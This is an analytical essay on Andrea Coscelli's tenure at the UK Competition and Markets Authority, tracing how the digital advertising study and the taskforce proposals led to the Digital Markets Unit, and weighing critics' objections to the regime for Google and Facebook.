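# Andrea Coscelli and the UK's Digital Markets Unit

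## Why Coscelli came to favour regulating the largest digital firms

Andrea Coscelli is an Italian-British economist who was chief executive of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition watchdog, from July 2016 to July 2022. His official biography, *Dr Andrea Coscelli CBE*, lists a doctorate from Stanford University, consulting posts at Lexecon and Charles River Associates, and a period as director of economic analysis in the competition group at Ofcom, the communications regulator. He joined the CMA as an executive director in 2013. The Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, extended his term as chief executive to July 2022, according to Competition Policy International's *Andrea Coscelli Reappointed As CEO Of UK's CMA*.

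The CMA is an independent government department that enforces competition and consumer law, reviews mergers and investigates markets that seem to work badly. In his last years there, Coscelli came to argue that these powers could not restrain the largest digital firms, especially Google and Facebook, and that a regulator should set rules for them in advance. The government opened a Digital Markets Unit (DMU) inside the CMA for that purpose in April 2021, but Parliament did not give it legal powers until the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

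Competition law mostly deals with conduct after it has happened. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, but not from holding a monopoly. An authority that suspects abuse has to identify a specific practice, show that it harms competition, and defend its decision on appeal, by which time the rival that complained may have left the market. Under ex ante regulation, a regulator first decides which firms hold entrenched power and then sets rules for how they must behave, so that breaking a rule is itself an offence. If a search engine ranked its own shopping service above everyone else's, for example, a competition authority would need to prove the damage, whereas a regulator could already have a rule about rankings in force. Regulation is faster and clearer, but a rule written in advance may also forbid conduct that would have done no harm.

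### The Furman review and the advertising study

The proposal for a digital regulator came from the Digital Competition Expert Panel rather than from Coscelli. The Chancellor, Philip Hammond, appointed the panel in 2018 to examine competition in the digital economy, and Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist, chaired it. Its 2019 report, *Unlocking digital competition* (the Furman review), rejected both the view that digital platforms are natural monopolies that governments should control as they control electricity distributors, and the opposite view that competition among platforms was already adequate.

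The panel's diagnosis centred on "tipping", in which one firm takes most of the market once it passes a certain size. Economies of scale, network effects (a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join) and people's habit of keeping default settings can combine to cause this. It can happen without any misconduct, in which case a law against misconduct does not help. The panel therefore proposed a digital markets unit that would write a code of conduct for firms with "strategic market status" (SMS), meaning enduring power over a bottleneck in the market. The unit would also have powers to make data easier to move between services and to open some of it to competitors.

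The panel thought the existing competition law framework was appropriate, but complained that authorities had used it on digital firms very rarely and too slowly. The CMA could restrain a suspect practice while a case was running, but had not yet used its expanded powers to do so. The five largest firms had made over 400 acquisitions worldwide in ten years, and no authority had blocked any of them. The panel also acknowledged that regulators know far less than the companies they oversee and may end up serving those companies' interests.

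Coscelli's first public response to the report by Furman's panel was guarded. In a statement from the CMA (2019) on the day the report was published, he praised the panel's "invaluable insight" into updating the competition framework but did not call for a new regulator. This omission proves little, because officials seldom commit themselves so soon. Sixteen months later, after the CMA had carried out the study of digital advertising that the panel had recommended, he was asking outright for a new regime.

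That study ran from July 2019 to July 2020, and the CMA could compel firms to provide evidence for it. The CMA issued more than 100 statutory notices and received over five terabytes of data, according to its slide summary, *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020). Its final report, *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020), estimated that advertisers spent about £14 billion on digital advertising in the UK in 2019, or £500 per household, and that around 80% of it went to Google and Facebook.

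| | Google | Facebook (with Instagram) |
|---|---|---|
| Main UK advertising market, 2019 | Search, £7.3 billion | Display, £5.5 billion |
| Share of that market | Over 90% | Over 50% |
| Growth in revenue | Revenue per search more than doubled from 2011 | Revenue per user rose from under £5 in 2011 to over £50 in 2019 |
| Return on capital, 2018 | Over 40% | Around 50% |
| Estimated cost of capital, 2018 | Around 9% | Around 9% |

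The CMA accepted that both firms had grown by offering better products, and that a large market share need not mean weak competition if rivals can still enter the market, but it found that they no longer could. Search engines use data on what people type and click to improve their results, and Google had far more of this data than Microsoft's Bing, its only fully independent competitor in general search. Google also paid around £1.2 billion in 2019 to be the default search engine on devices and browsers in the UK, most of it to Apple. Being the default brought Google more searches, and therefore more data and more advertising revenue, and it could use that revenue to pay for further default deals. For Facebook's rivals, the barrier was that people join the service their friends already use.

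The study found that Google's prices for search advertising were 30% to 40% higher than Bing's on both desktop and mobile. In *Opening the Black Box*, Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) explained how they and their CMA colleagues made the comparison. They collected every search that people in the UK ran on Google and Bing in a single week of 2020, between three and four billion in all. Advertisers pay per click, and a click on an insurance advertisement costs far more than most, so simple averages would mostly have reflected differences in what each engine's users searched for. The team therefore compared the price of the top text advertisement for queries that appeared on both engines, treating desktop and mobile separately.

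A click from a Google user might be worth more to the advertiser than one from a Bing user, so the team also compared what the winning advertiser paid with what it had bid. If an advertiser bids £1 on each engine and pays 60p on one and 75p on the other, the second engine has captured 25% more of the click's value to the advertiser. By this measure, Google was 10% to 20% above Bing on desktop and 20% to 30% above it on mobile. The check works best where advertisers choose their own bids, but between 40% and 50% of Google's UK search revenue came from advertisers who let Google's software bid for them, and the team could not tell from the data which bids those were.

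According to *Appendix Q*, the part of the CMA's study on the exploitation of market power, Google objected that like-for-like comparison is inherently difficult and that digital advertising prices had fallen by more than 40% since 2010. The CMA replied that the fall referred to the United States and to digital advertising generally, whereas Google's own UK prices per click had risen somewhat. But it conceded that Bing's prices are no guide to what advertisers would pay in a competitive market. It also accepted that some of the gap could come from Google's advantages in data and scale, or from having more bidders in each auction, which pushes the price closer to the winning bid. The figure is good evidence that Google could charge more than its nearest rival, but it does not reliably show how much British advertisers were overpaying.

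The CMA's findings were mixed. Google acts as the intermediary at several stages in the sale of advertising space on other companies' websites, and Thornton and colleagues traced several billion transactions to look for hidden fees. Google kept about 30% of what advertisers spent when they used its tools throughout, and the team found no evidence that it systematically charged more than its competitors.

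The claim that Google's position would last has held up better than any estimate of overcharging. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) still put Google's share of UK searches above 90% and yearly spending on its search advertising above £10 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) objected that artificial intelligence had made the market very different from the one the CMA studied in 2020.

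The CMA favoured a regulator over prosecution because it reasoned that its existing powers dealt with practices one at a time, while the barriers it had found strengthened one another, and that remedies in such fast-moving markets would need regular revision. It could also have opened a market investigation, a broader instrument that allows it to study a whole market in depth and impose remedies once, at the end. In its press release *New regime needed to take on tech giants*, the CMA declined to do so for the time being because it had recommended a new regime and was already leading a taskforce to advise ministers on the design. It kept the option open in case the government did too little.

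### The Fordham speech

In *Digital Markets*, a keynote to the annual conference of the Fordham Competition Law Institute in New York on 9 October 2020, Coscelli called the case for regulation "clearly made".

Coscelli's first concern was that some firms have substantial and enduring market power, protected by network effects. They can extend that power into neighbouring markets and use what he called envelopment strategies, surrounding the core business with other services that shield it. In an example from the CMA's study, Google owns a leading browser and a mobile operating system, through which people reach search engines, so a rival in search may have to compete in those markets too. His second concern was that many businesses can reach their customers only through these platforms, which can exploit that dependence or shut out an innovative competitor. He concluded that existing tools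 were "clearly not sufficient" to deal with this.

Companies had told the CMA that the power of some platforms threatened their existence, and Coscelli worried most that the next great innovation would never emerge. Nobody can measure that harm. This partly explains why the speech gave such prominence to the Bing comparison, which did produce a number. He quoted it without the qualifications that his officials had attached.

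Joseph Simons, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, had warned the audience about this immediately before Coscelli spoke, according to the transcript in the Fordham Competition Law Institute's *47th Annual Conference on International Antitrust Law and Policy* (2020). Simons complained that critics of American enforcement were drawing "overly broad conclusions" from economic studies with limited methods, and ignoring more obvious explanations. He was not talking about the CMA's work, which rested on far better data than most of the studies he had in mind, but it is still fair to ask whether the 30% to 40% figure has a more obvious explanation or is being used to support too broad a conclusion.

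The weakest step in the speech is the inference from the firms' market power to the inadequacy of existing tools. Coscelli spent much of the speech describing how the CMA was using the powers it had, and he noted that the European Commission had handled many of the biggest digital cases on Britain's behalf until Brexit. The CMA would be free to take on such cases only from January 2021, so he was not reporting a string of failed CMA cases against the large platforms. A sceptic could answer that authorities should first use the tools they have hardly tried. Coscelli's reply has to rest on the structure of these markets. If the barriers reinforce one another, winning a case about one practice leaves the other barriers in place.

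Coscelli did have an example of enforcement going wrong in Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, had cleared after a first-stage review. A committee of the US House of Representatives had recently published emails that Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2012, which showed that neutralising a competitive threat was a key reason for the deal. Coscelli said the Office of Fair Trading might well have opened an in-depth investigation if it had seen them. Strictly, this is an argument for demanding more documents in merger cases, which the CMA had begun to do.

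Coscelli drew precedents from industries that Britain already regulated. Economic regulation in Europe began by controlling the prices of former state monopolies, but over some thirty years it had shifted towards opening markets to newcomers. Ofcom, his former employer, had opened parts of BT's telephone network to competitors, who used them to sell more advanced broadband and were now investing in their own fibre networks. The CMA's own precedent was Open Banking, which obliges large banks to let customers share their account data with other providers. Products built on it had just passed two million users, which shows that people wanted the services but not whether banking had become cheaper or the big banks weaker.

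His proposals for digital markets followed the same pattern. He wanted a code of conduct for the most powerful firms, together with orders aimed at the sources of their power, such as making Google share its search data with rivals. He kept breakups in reserve, saying that structural solutions "might be needed in some cases if regulation is not effective", and pointed out that the House committee had made similar recommendations. He also intended to keep much of ordinary competition analysis. A regulator would still have to establish market power and accept that a practice such as a firm favouring its own services sometimes benefits competition.

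While describing the CMA's data unit, whose staff included physicists and applied mathematicians, Coscelli said it was unacceptable for firms to be unable to explain the outputs of their algorithms. This concern went beyond advertising, but the advertising study had given him reason for it. Newspapers had told the CMA that changes to Google's and Facebook's ranking algorithms had cut their traffic dramatically overnight, and over 90% of Facebook's UK advertisers let its software set their bids with no maximum. People who cannot see how an algorithm reached a decision have little chance of contesting it. The CMA planned to examine how a duty to make algorithms auditable and explainable might work in practice.

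### The Bannerman lecture

At Fordham Coscelli had argued from the markets. Four months later he looked at the habits of competition authorities themselves. Coscelli, in *Ahead of the curve*, delivered on 9 February 2021 in association with Australia's competition authority, named three principles that had guided agencies like his for twenty or thirty years:

1. Economic analysis, centred on the welfare of consumers, should decide whether to stop a merger or a business practice.
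2. Authorities should be cautious when they are uncertain, because excessive enforcement can deter investment and innovation.
3. Competitive markets are preferable to regulation.

Coscelli kept almost all of the consumer-welfare principle. Some reformers wanted authorities to protect workers or small businesses as well, or to serve industrial strategy. Coscelli asked what an authority should do with a merger that would harm consumers but save jobs, and doubted that unelected officials should decide. He borrowed a point from William Kovacic, a member of the CMA's board, that anyone who adds objectives has to state the exchange rate between them. He thought consumer welfare was broader than price and could include quality, innovation, privacy and even the resilience of supply chains. He did complain that the evidence in merger and competition cases comes overwhelmingly from the companies and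 their advisers, and that consumers are barely heard.

Coscelli revised the principle of caution most. He argued that authorities knew much more about digital markets than they had five years earlier, so they had less reason to be cautious. Where doubt remained, they had to weigh the risk of doing too much against the risk of doing too little. He thought that markets that tip quickly towards monopoly were unlikely to correct themselves, and that enforcement in them often came too late. He therefore rejected, for those markets, the traditional argument for restraint, which assumes that a market will correct an authority's failure to act while a mistaken ban persists. He again cited the 400 unblocked acquisitions, and found it very hard to believe with hindsight that the balance had been right. The number is suggestive, but it does not establish how many of those deals did harm, and Furman's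 panel had thought that many digital mergers might benefit consumers.

Coscelli called the preference for competition over regulation "a good starting point", even though he had just advised the government to regulate. The CMA's work on pharmacies and legal services had taught him that well-meant but badly designed rules can protect established firms from newcomers. But he rejected the assumption that regulation usually harms competition. He again used Open Banking as a counterexample, since it was regulatory in substance and had made room for new products. The measures he had in mind for digital platforms, such as requiring them to work with competing services or to rank results without discrimination, were also meant to let rivals in.

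Coscelli said that none of the three principles was necessarily wrong, but that "in combination" they had led to legitimate concerns. He did not explain how they had caused authorities to fall behind, though his examples suggest a mechanism. An authority that must prove effects on consumers relies largely on evidence from the firms it is investigating. When that evidence is inconclusive, as it tends to be for a young company that might have become a rival, a cautious authority allows the deal or practice. A preference for competition over regulation then means there are no rules that might catch the problem later. This account is plausible, and it explains why he could defend all three principles and still want a regulator. By the time he spoke, the government had committed to setting up the Digital Markets Unit that April, and the CMA had advised ministers on the regime the unit should run.

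## The regime proposed in December 2020 and the objections to it

The advice to ministers came from the Digital Markets Taskforce, which the government had asked the CMA in March 2020 to lead. The CMA worked with Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, also took part. Ministers had already accepted the recommendations of Furman's panel, so the taskforce had to work out how to choose the firms, what rules to set and what powers the regulator would need.

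The Digital Markets Taskforce published *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets* on 8 December 2020, with fifteen main recommendations. In a CMA press release, Coscelli said that consumers and businesses who rely on Google and Facebook deserved fair treatment and that competitors deserved a level playing field. He called for "a modern regulatory regime that can enable innovation to thrive" and act swiftly to prevent problems. His critics thought such a regime would hinder innovation.

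### Choosing the firms

A firm would have SMS only if it held substantial, entrenched market power in at least one digital activity, and if that power gave it a "strategic position". Market power is substantial when users have no good alternative and other suppliers are unlikely to enter or expand, so that the firm can raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers. It would count as entrenched only if competitors were unlikely to erode it soon. The Digital Markets Taskforce wanted to leave temporary market power alone because the prospect of high profits encourages firms to invest and innovate.

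A firm would hold a strategic position if the effects of its power were particularly widespread or significant. The regulator might consider the size of the service, or whether many kinds of business depended on it to reach their customers. It could also consider whether the firm could extend its power into other activities, set the rules for other companies, or affect markets of social or cultural importance, but no single factor would be essential.

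The DMU would assess an activity, meaning a group of products with a common function, without having to formally define a market. Defining a market means identifying which products compete with each other, and firms in competition cases often contest the result. The taskforce thought this approach too rigid for digital services that overlap in complicated ways. Dropping the requirement would save time but also remove one of the checks on the regulator's reasoning. The DMU would have 12 months to decide on a designation, which would last five years unless circumstances changed materially.

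### Rules, interventions and penalties

Designation would expose a firm to three sets of measures.

| | Purpose | Where it would apply | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Stop the firm exploiting users or shutting out rivals | The designated activity, plus one principle for the whole firm | Six months to investigate a breach |
| PCI | Weaken the source of the firm's power | Anywhere in the firm, if the problem relates to the designated activity | 12 months to investigate |
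| Merger rules | Examine acquisitions more closely | The whole firm | The existing timetable for in-depth reviews |

Parliament would write the code's three objectives into law. "Fair trading" meant that the firm had to treat users fairly and deal with them on reasonable commercial terms. "Open choices" meant that users could choose freely between the firm's services and those of others, and "trust and transparency" meant that the firm had to give them clear information. The DMU would then write binding principles for each firm and add guidance with examples. For a principle of fair contract terms, the Digital Markets Taskforce suggested guidance that a default term might be unfair to small advertisers if it cost them more than the alternatives and gave them nothing in return. The DMU could exempt conduct that brought enough benefits. It could judge whether terms were fair, but it could not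 set prices.

The taskforce also proposed pro-competitive interventions (PCIs), because a code limits how a firm uses its power but doesn't remove that power. PCIs might require a firm to share data, make its products work with those of rivals, or run two of its businesses separately. The DMU would have to show an adverse effect on competition or consumers, and that its remedy was effective and proportionate. It could start with a modest measure and add to it later. It could not force a firm to sell a business. The taskforce left that power with the CMA, at the end of a market investigation, because a sale interferes more with property rights and is irreversible.

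For intentional or negligent breaches, the DMU could fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as in competition law. It would handle fines separately from the six-month investigation, whose main purpose would be to bring the firm back into compliance. Firms would also have to name senior staff with authority over the UK business to take responsibility for compliance.

Coscelli said more about enforcement on 8 February 2022, when he and Will Hayter, the senior director of the DMU, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He said that fining powers had to be very substantial because some of the largest firms had a history of non-compliance (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). The CMA had fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, twice during one merger investigation, and the Dutch competition authority had just fined Apple for the third time.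 Hayter recalled that Facebook's share price had risen when it agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion. The rise suggests that $5 billion was not much of a deterrent, although investors may simply have feared worse. Hayter said that a maximum fine of 10% of turnover could run to tens of billions.

Coscelli also wanted Parliament to seriously consider making senior managers personally liable, as they are in financial services. The CMA was already getting five to ten company directors disqualified each year, mostly in cartel cases, and senior lawyers had told it that executives pay attention when their careers are at risk. Lord Foster asked what would stop a global company from moving the responsible manager abroad. Coscelli replied that other sectors had made such rules work and that these companies needed proper oversight in Britain, but he did not explain how the CMA would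 pursue a manager who had left the country.

### How the scheme would have applied to Google search

Google's search engine illustrates how the parts of the 2020 proposal would have fitted together, though the rules Google later faced may differ from those proposed.

The DMU would begin by assessing search as an activity, separately from Google's app store. The evidence would include Google's share of over 90% of UK search advertising and its hold on default settings. *Appendix V* of the CMA's advertising study reports that Google was the initial default on at least 94% of mobile devices and had 97% of mobile searches. Defaults do not fully explain Google's share of searches, since Bing was the initial default on around 68% of desktop computers but had only 13% of desktop searches. The DMU would therefore have to examine why so many people switched to Google, and whether a rival could ever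 match the quality of its results. Google's strategic position would be easier to establish, because most of the population uses Google and businesses of all kinds need it to reach customers.

The DMU would draft Google's code during the same 12 months. Under the objective of open choices, one principle might forbid Google from unfairly favouring its own services in search results. If Google then moved its shopping service above rivals that better matched the query, the DMU could order Google to reverse the change during its investigation, and would have six months to reach a decision. The principle would govern the ranking of results but would not otherwise regulate the shopping service. If the DMU found a breach, it could order only what was needed to end it.

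Google could obey every rule in its code and keep its lead, because its rivals would still lack data. When someone searches for an ambiguous phrase and clicks on the third result instead of the first, that click is evidence of what people mean by the phrase. A PCI could make Google share its click and query data with other search engines to help them improve their results. The DMU would first have to show that Google's advantage harmed competition and that sharing was a proportionate response. It would also consult the ICO about protecting the people whose searches were recorded, and could run a trial before settling the details. The European Commission proposed a remedy of this sort under EU law in April 2026 (*Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data*, 2026).

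During the advertising study, Apple had argued that if Google's data improves its search results, any remedy that leaves Google with less data will make them worse. Apple was referring to limits on default deals, which work by sending searches to other search engines. The CMA replied that Google was so large that only a dramatic fall in searches would affect the quality of its results. Data sharing largely avoids the problem because Google keeps its existing data.

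### The merger proposal

The Digital Markets Taskforce identified several ways acquisitions by large platforms could escape British merger control. The CMA could review a deal only if the target had UK revenue of at least £70 million, or if the two firms supplied the same kind of product and together accounted for at least 25% of its supply. Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze had met the second test. But a young company with a free product may have almost no revenue, and a platform that buys a company in a neighbouring market may not supply the same kind of product. Firms also did not have to notify the CMA, so they could complete a deal and start combining the businesses before the CMA reviewed it.

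Furman's panel had counted 400 acquisitions by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple between 2008 and 2018, none of which was blocked. The Digital Markets Taskforce's *Appendix F* says that competition authorities reviewed only a handful of them. The median age of the companies bought was two and a half years for Facebook and four years for Google. The pace was increasing, and Coscelli pointed out in an article on merger control that close to 250 of the deals came in the most recent five years.

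Under the proposal, an SMS firm would have to tell the CMA about every acquisition. If a deal was large enough and had a clear connection to the UK, the firm would also have to wait for clearance before completing it. The most disputed change concerned the standard of proof. Under the existing rules, the CMA could stop a merger after an in-depth investigation only if the merger was more likely than not to reduce competition substantially. For SMS firms, a "realistic prospect" of that outcome would be enough. The CMA already used this lower standard when deciding whether to open an in-depth investigation.

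Coscelli gave his reason in the Bannerman lecture, while arguing against excessive caution. The News Media Association's *Coscelli* quotes him as saying that in many digital mergers "the risk of consumer harm from under-enforcement is high". Suppose a start-up has a 30% chance of becoming a rival that would save consumers £1 billion. Letting a dominant platform buy it has an expected cost to consumers of £300 million, but the CMA would have to allow the deal because the harm is less likely than not.

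This argument supports weighing the size of the possible harm against its probability, as Furman's panel had recommended. The taskforce found that idea attractive in theory but doubted that the CMA could apply it transparently and robustly. A realistic-prospect test is simpler, but it lowers the required probability for every SMS merger, including those that could do little harm. The taskforce expected most acquisitions by SMS firms to be harmless and acknowledged the risk of blocking too many.

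The case for the lower standard weakened somewhat a year later, when the CMA used the existing standard to block Meta's purchase of Giphy, a supplier of animated images. Coscelli told the Communications and Digital Committee that no authority had previously stopped a big platform from buying a competitor. *Powering up* (2022), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, argued that the CMA already had adequate tools for digital markets, and the Giphy decision is some evidence for that view. But a single case, which Meta was then appealing, could not show whether the CMA would have stopped deals for companies whose future was harder to predict.

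### Ginsburg's objections

Coscelli defended the plan on 28 October 2021 in the IEA's *Beesley Lecture* (2021). Douglas Ginsburg, an American appeals judge who chaired the international advisory board of George Mason University's Global Antitrust Institute, responded. In *On the Proposed Digital Markets Unit* (2021), Ginsburg praised Coscelli as one of the most talented heads a competition agency had ever had, but accused him of the "Nirvana Fallacy", comparing an imperfect market with a perfect regulator. According to Ginsburg, Coscelli had promised an evidence-based, tailored and predictable regime that would cover only a few firms.

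Ginsburg doubted that the number would stay small. Almost every large retailer now sells online, and a bank is in a sense a platform that brings savers and borrowers together. He asked whether the DMU would pursue the supermarket chain Aldi or the dating site Match.com, and predicted that fear of designation would discourage innovation well beyond the largest platforms.

The Digital Markets Taskforce had addressed a case much like the Aldi example, saying that a high-street retailer was unlikely to come within the regime merely by opening an online shop. It had also suggested that the DMU concentrate on firms with UK revenue above £1 billion, particularly those with more than £25 billion worldwide. A big supermarket could exceed those figures, so its main protection would be that the DMU had to prove entrenched market power and a strategic position. But Ginsburg's concern about the limits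 had some basis, since the taskforce wanted to keep the revenue figures in guidance that the DMU could change. Parliament later made minimum turnover a legal condition, and the CMA's *Competition for growth* records designations of Google and Apple. These facts do not show whether covered firms would innovate less or withhold products from Britain. Ginsburg did not measure that effect, nor did the taskforce measure the innovation it hoped to release.

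Ginsburg's second objection was that a firm with power in one line of business would carry its designation into all the others, which would discourage it from diversifying and handicap it where it was a challenger. He was right about the legal status, because the taskforce did want SMS to apply to the whole corporate group, partly so that a firm could not escape it by reorganising. But he was mostly wrong about the consequences, because the taskforce confined nearly all of the code to the designated activity. It did so for much the same reason that Ginsburg gave, that an SMS firm might be a disruptive newcomer elsewhere. The UK government had likewise consulted in July 2021 on a regime aimed at "those firms and activities where the risk of harm is greatest".

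Some of the rules would still apply outside the designated activity. The merger rules would cover all the firm's acquisitions, and a PCI could apply to any part of the business if the problem related to the designated activity. One principle of the code would also forbid changes to other products that further entrenched the firm's power, unless it could show that customers benefited. Ginsburg's worry is reasonable about these measures, though they are much narrower than what he described, which was regulation of every business a firm runs.

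His criticism of the code's objectives was stronger. He argued that fairness, openness and trust are hard to define and probably impossible to quantify, so the DMU could use them to justify almost any decision. They can also conflict. Apple restricts app developers more tightly than Google does and gives users more privacy, so a regulator has to decide how much privacy to give up for more choice. The taskforce responded to such concerns by proposing detailed principles and guidance under the objectives, with required consultation on them. Designations and PCIs would also rest on evidence about market power and its effects, which economists know how to test. In his evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee, Coscelli compared the arrangement to financial regulation, in which the law sets broad principles and the regulator fills in the detail. That precedent shows that such a system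 can work, but it does not help the DMU choose between privacy and openness. Ginsburg's criticism remains valid on this point because the taskforce did not rank its objectives.

On mergers, Ginsburg said that the authorities would presume an SMS firm's acquisition to be unlawful unless the firm proved otherwise. The taskforce had considered reversing the burden of proof but decided against it because firms would struggle to prove that even harmless deals were harmless. Ginsburg also discussed the realistic-prospect standard, which he thought might in practice mean a probability well below 50%. The government's definition supports his reading. A critic of the plan quoted it in the Entrepreneurs Network's *Speech to TechUK Panel on Digital Competition* as a "greater than fanciful" chance. The CMA would still formally have to make the case, but if it needs to show so little, a firm can win only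 by ruling out almost any plausible harm. Coscelli had explained why he wanted a lower standard but had not shown why it should be this low.

Ginsburg complained that the DMU's designations and orders would normally stay in force while a firm appealed against them. He said that in every jurisdiction he knew, this happened only in exceptional circumstances. He added that judges would defer so heavily to the regulator that they might never correct its mistakes.

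The Digital Markets Taskforce recommended a judicial review standard, under which a tribunal examines whether a decision was lawful and the evidence behind it, but does not replace the regulator's judgement with its own. Parliament had moved Ofcom's communications appeals to the same standard in 2017. Hayter confirmed to the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA also wanted orders to remain in force during an appeal. He argued that if an appeal suspended the order and reopened all the facts, it would be a "one-way bet" for the incumbent, which would profit from every month of delay while its rivals lost business.

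Coscelli cited the European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service. He said British businesses had complained about some of the practices almost 15 years earlier, and the litigation was still going on. He also described a call with Facebook in which 15 of the company's 16 representatives were lawyers. The CMA could manage no more than nine cases in litigation at once, and he feared that a flood of appeals would paralyse the DMU. He pointed out that firms would still have three levels of appeal, from the specialist Competition Appeal Tribunal up to the Supreme Court.

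This is a good answer for orders that a court can undo. If Google had to change its rankings and later won its appeal, it could change them back, although it would have lost some revenue in the meantime. Data sharing is harder to reverse. Ginsburg cited an American case in which a court made LinkedIn let a company called hiQ copy its users' profiles while their lawsuit continued. The court later found hiQ's competition arguments implausible, but by then hiQ had been collecting the data for a long time. An order to open Google's click and query data would carry the same risk, which Coscelli and Hayter did not address in their argument for immediate effect.

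## The Digital Markets Unit without legal powers, April 2021 to July 2022

The DMU opened on 7 April 2021. Ministers described it as "a tough new regulator" in the UK government's *New watchdog to boost online competition launches*, but it had no powers of its own. It could not designate a firm, write a code of conduct, order a PCI or impose a fine until Parliament passed a law. In his statement for the launch, Coscelli said he was confident that the unit would help innovation to thrive "when given the powers it needs".

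In the meantime the DMU was a team of officials inside the CMA. Under its terms of reference, the UK government's *Digital Markets Unit (non-statutory)* (2021), it would recruit specialists, prepare guidance, advise ministers on the legislation and gather evidence about digital markets. Ministers also asked it to study, with Ofcom, how a code might govern dealings between platforms and news publishers. The CMA and Ofcom delivered their advice in November 2021 and published it in May 2022. Ministers then told Parliament, in the UK Parliament's *Consultation Response* (2022), that they were considering "final offer arbitration" as a last resort in disputes over terms. Under this method, which Australia had adopted, each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one, so an extreme demand is likely to lose.

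On 1 February 2022 Coscelli told MPs that the unit had about 50 of a projected 250 people, according to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). He had money to hire ten more that year, and the rest would follow only when the legislation was well advanced. He defended the early start by saying that nobody can recruit 250 specialists at once, and that the staff were already helping with the CMA's existing cases and preparing the law.

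Coscelli said that the Treasury had given the CMA the funding it asked for, with its total budget due to reach £130 million, double the pre-Brexit figure. His difficulty was pay, because the CMA had to follow civil service scales while competing for staff with law firms and technology companies. Ofcom and the FCA, which raise levies from industry, have more freedom over salaries. He told the Communications and Digital Committee a week later that he would rather run a slightly smaller institution and pay people more. Hayter expected the DMU's staff, by then about 60, "probably" to treble once the law was in place, but the expansion did not follow. The CMA (2022) counted roughly 70 people in the unit that May, and Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope it is* puts the figure at 62 some time after the regime took effect in January 2025, against a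 plan for 200.

### Plan A and plan B

At both hearings Coscelli described two options. Under "plan A", the CMA would wait for the new powers, then designate Google and Facebook and give them codes of conduct. Under "plan B", it would use its existing powers, mainly by opening the market investigation into online advertising that it had declined to open in July 2020. The CMA's board was due to discuss this in March 2022. If it decided to go ahead, Coscelli expected to need two or three months to launch the investigation and another 12 to 18 months to complete it.

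He preferred to wait mainly because a market investigation allows only one intervention, and the CMA had argued since 2020 that remedies in these markets would need regular revision. It had seen one-off remedies go out of date, and Coscelli compared the procedure to the royal commissions of 40 or 50 years earlier, which looked at a problem, proposed solutions and stopped there. Hayter added that the same few firms held strong positions in several connected markets, and that separate inquiries made it hard to address the connections.

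Coscelli also hoped to benefit from American litigation. Google's advertising businesses operate as one system worldwide, and he thought a US court might break up part of it. He doubted that Britain could do so alone, because any remedy had to be proportionate and Britain accounted for only 5% to 7% of global revenue in many of these markets, against 30% to 40% for the United States. This is a good reason for the CMA not to order a worldwide breakup, but a weaker one for not investigating at all, because Coscelli told the same committee that rules of behaviour were often the better remedy for an international problem.

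His last reason was the risk of spending years in court, as had happened with antitrust cases. That comparison somewhat overstated the risk of plan B, because firms can challenge a market investigation only under the judicial review standard, the standard he wanted for the DMU. The Competition Appeal Tribunal had also just rejected Motorola's challenge to an ongoing investigation.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had heard the case against waiting on the afternoon of 1 February from two specialists in competition law, whose testimony is in its *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2022). Damien Geradin, a professor at Tilburg University and a practising lawyer who advised associations of app developers, admired the CMA's advertising study but regretted that no market investigation had followed. He said that if one had, Britain would already have remedies or be close to them. An 18-month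 investigation opened in July 2020 would indeed have ended in January 2022. He worried that the CMA was "putting all its eggs into the DMU basket", but he mostly blamed the slow progress of the legislation.

Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, was much harsher. She said the CMA "has not done its job", because it had neglected powers it had held for many years and left consumers to sue the platforms themselves. She also thought its recent cases concentrated on practices that shut out competitors, when it should have been tackling direct exploitation of consumers. She had a stake in that argument because she was suing Facebook on behalf of 44 million British users, as she told the committee.

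Coscelli had read the transcript before he appeared. He called some of the criticism "a bit simplistic" and said that people usually accused the CMA of intervening too much. He said the CMA had no legal power to make platforms pay publishers, so it could only wait. But he accepted that the complaint was "legitimate" for online advertising, where the CMA did have powers. In July 2020, competition lawyers had already warned the same committee about the dangers of delay and called for immediate investigations of Google and Facebook, according to the News Media Association's *Swift Enforcement Action Called For In Wake Of CMA Report* (2020).

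### What the CMA did with its existing powers

The CMA had been free to open the largest cases only since January 2021, but by February 2022 it already had three antitrust investigations under way into big platforms. One concerned Apple's terms for app developers. Another examined whether Meta was using data it had collected from other businesses to launch copies of their products.

The third investigation dealt with Google's "Privacy Sandbox", a plan to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another, from its Chrome browser. Removing them would improve privacy but could leave Google's advertising competitors with less data than Google. Without any new law, the CMA obtained commitments from Google about how it would make the change, which Google said it would apply worldwide. Coscelli pointed out that this would make the CMA the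 overseer of a global change to the web.

The CMA acted most forcefully in November 2021, when it ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a company Meta had already bought. In June 2022 the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected most of Meta's appeal but found a fault in the CMA's procedure. The CMA repeated the order that October, and Meta sold Giphy to Shutterstock in 2023.

In March 2022 the CMA opened another antitrust case, into an advertising agreement between Google and Meta known as "Jedi Blue". Coscelli then wrote to the Lords committee promising more action while the CMA waited for its powers, according to Wired-Gov's *Lords Committee welcomes CMA commitment to tackling digital competition* (2022). The case covered only that agreement, and the CMA still did not investigate the advertising market as a whole.

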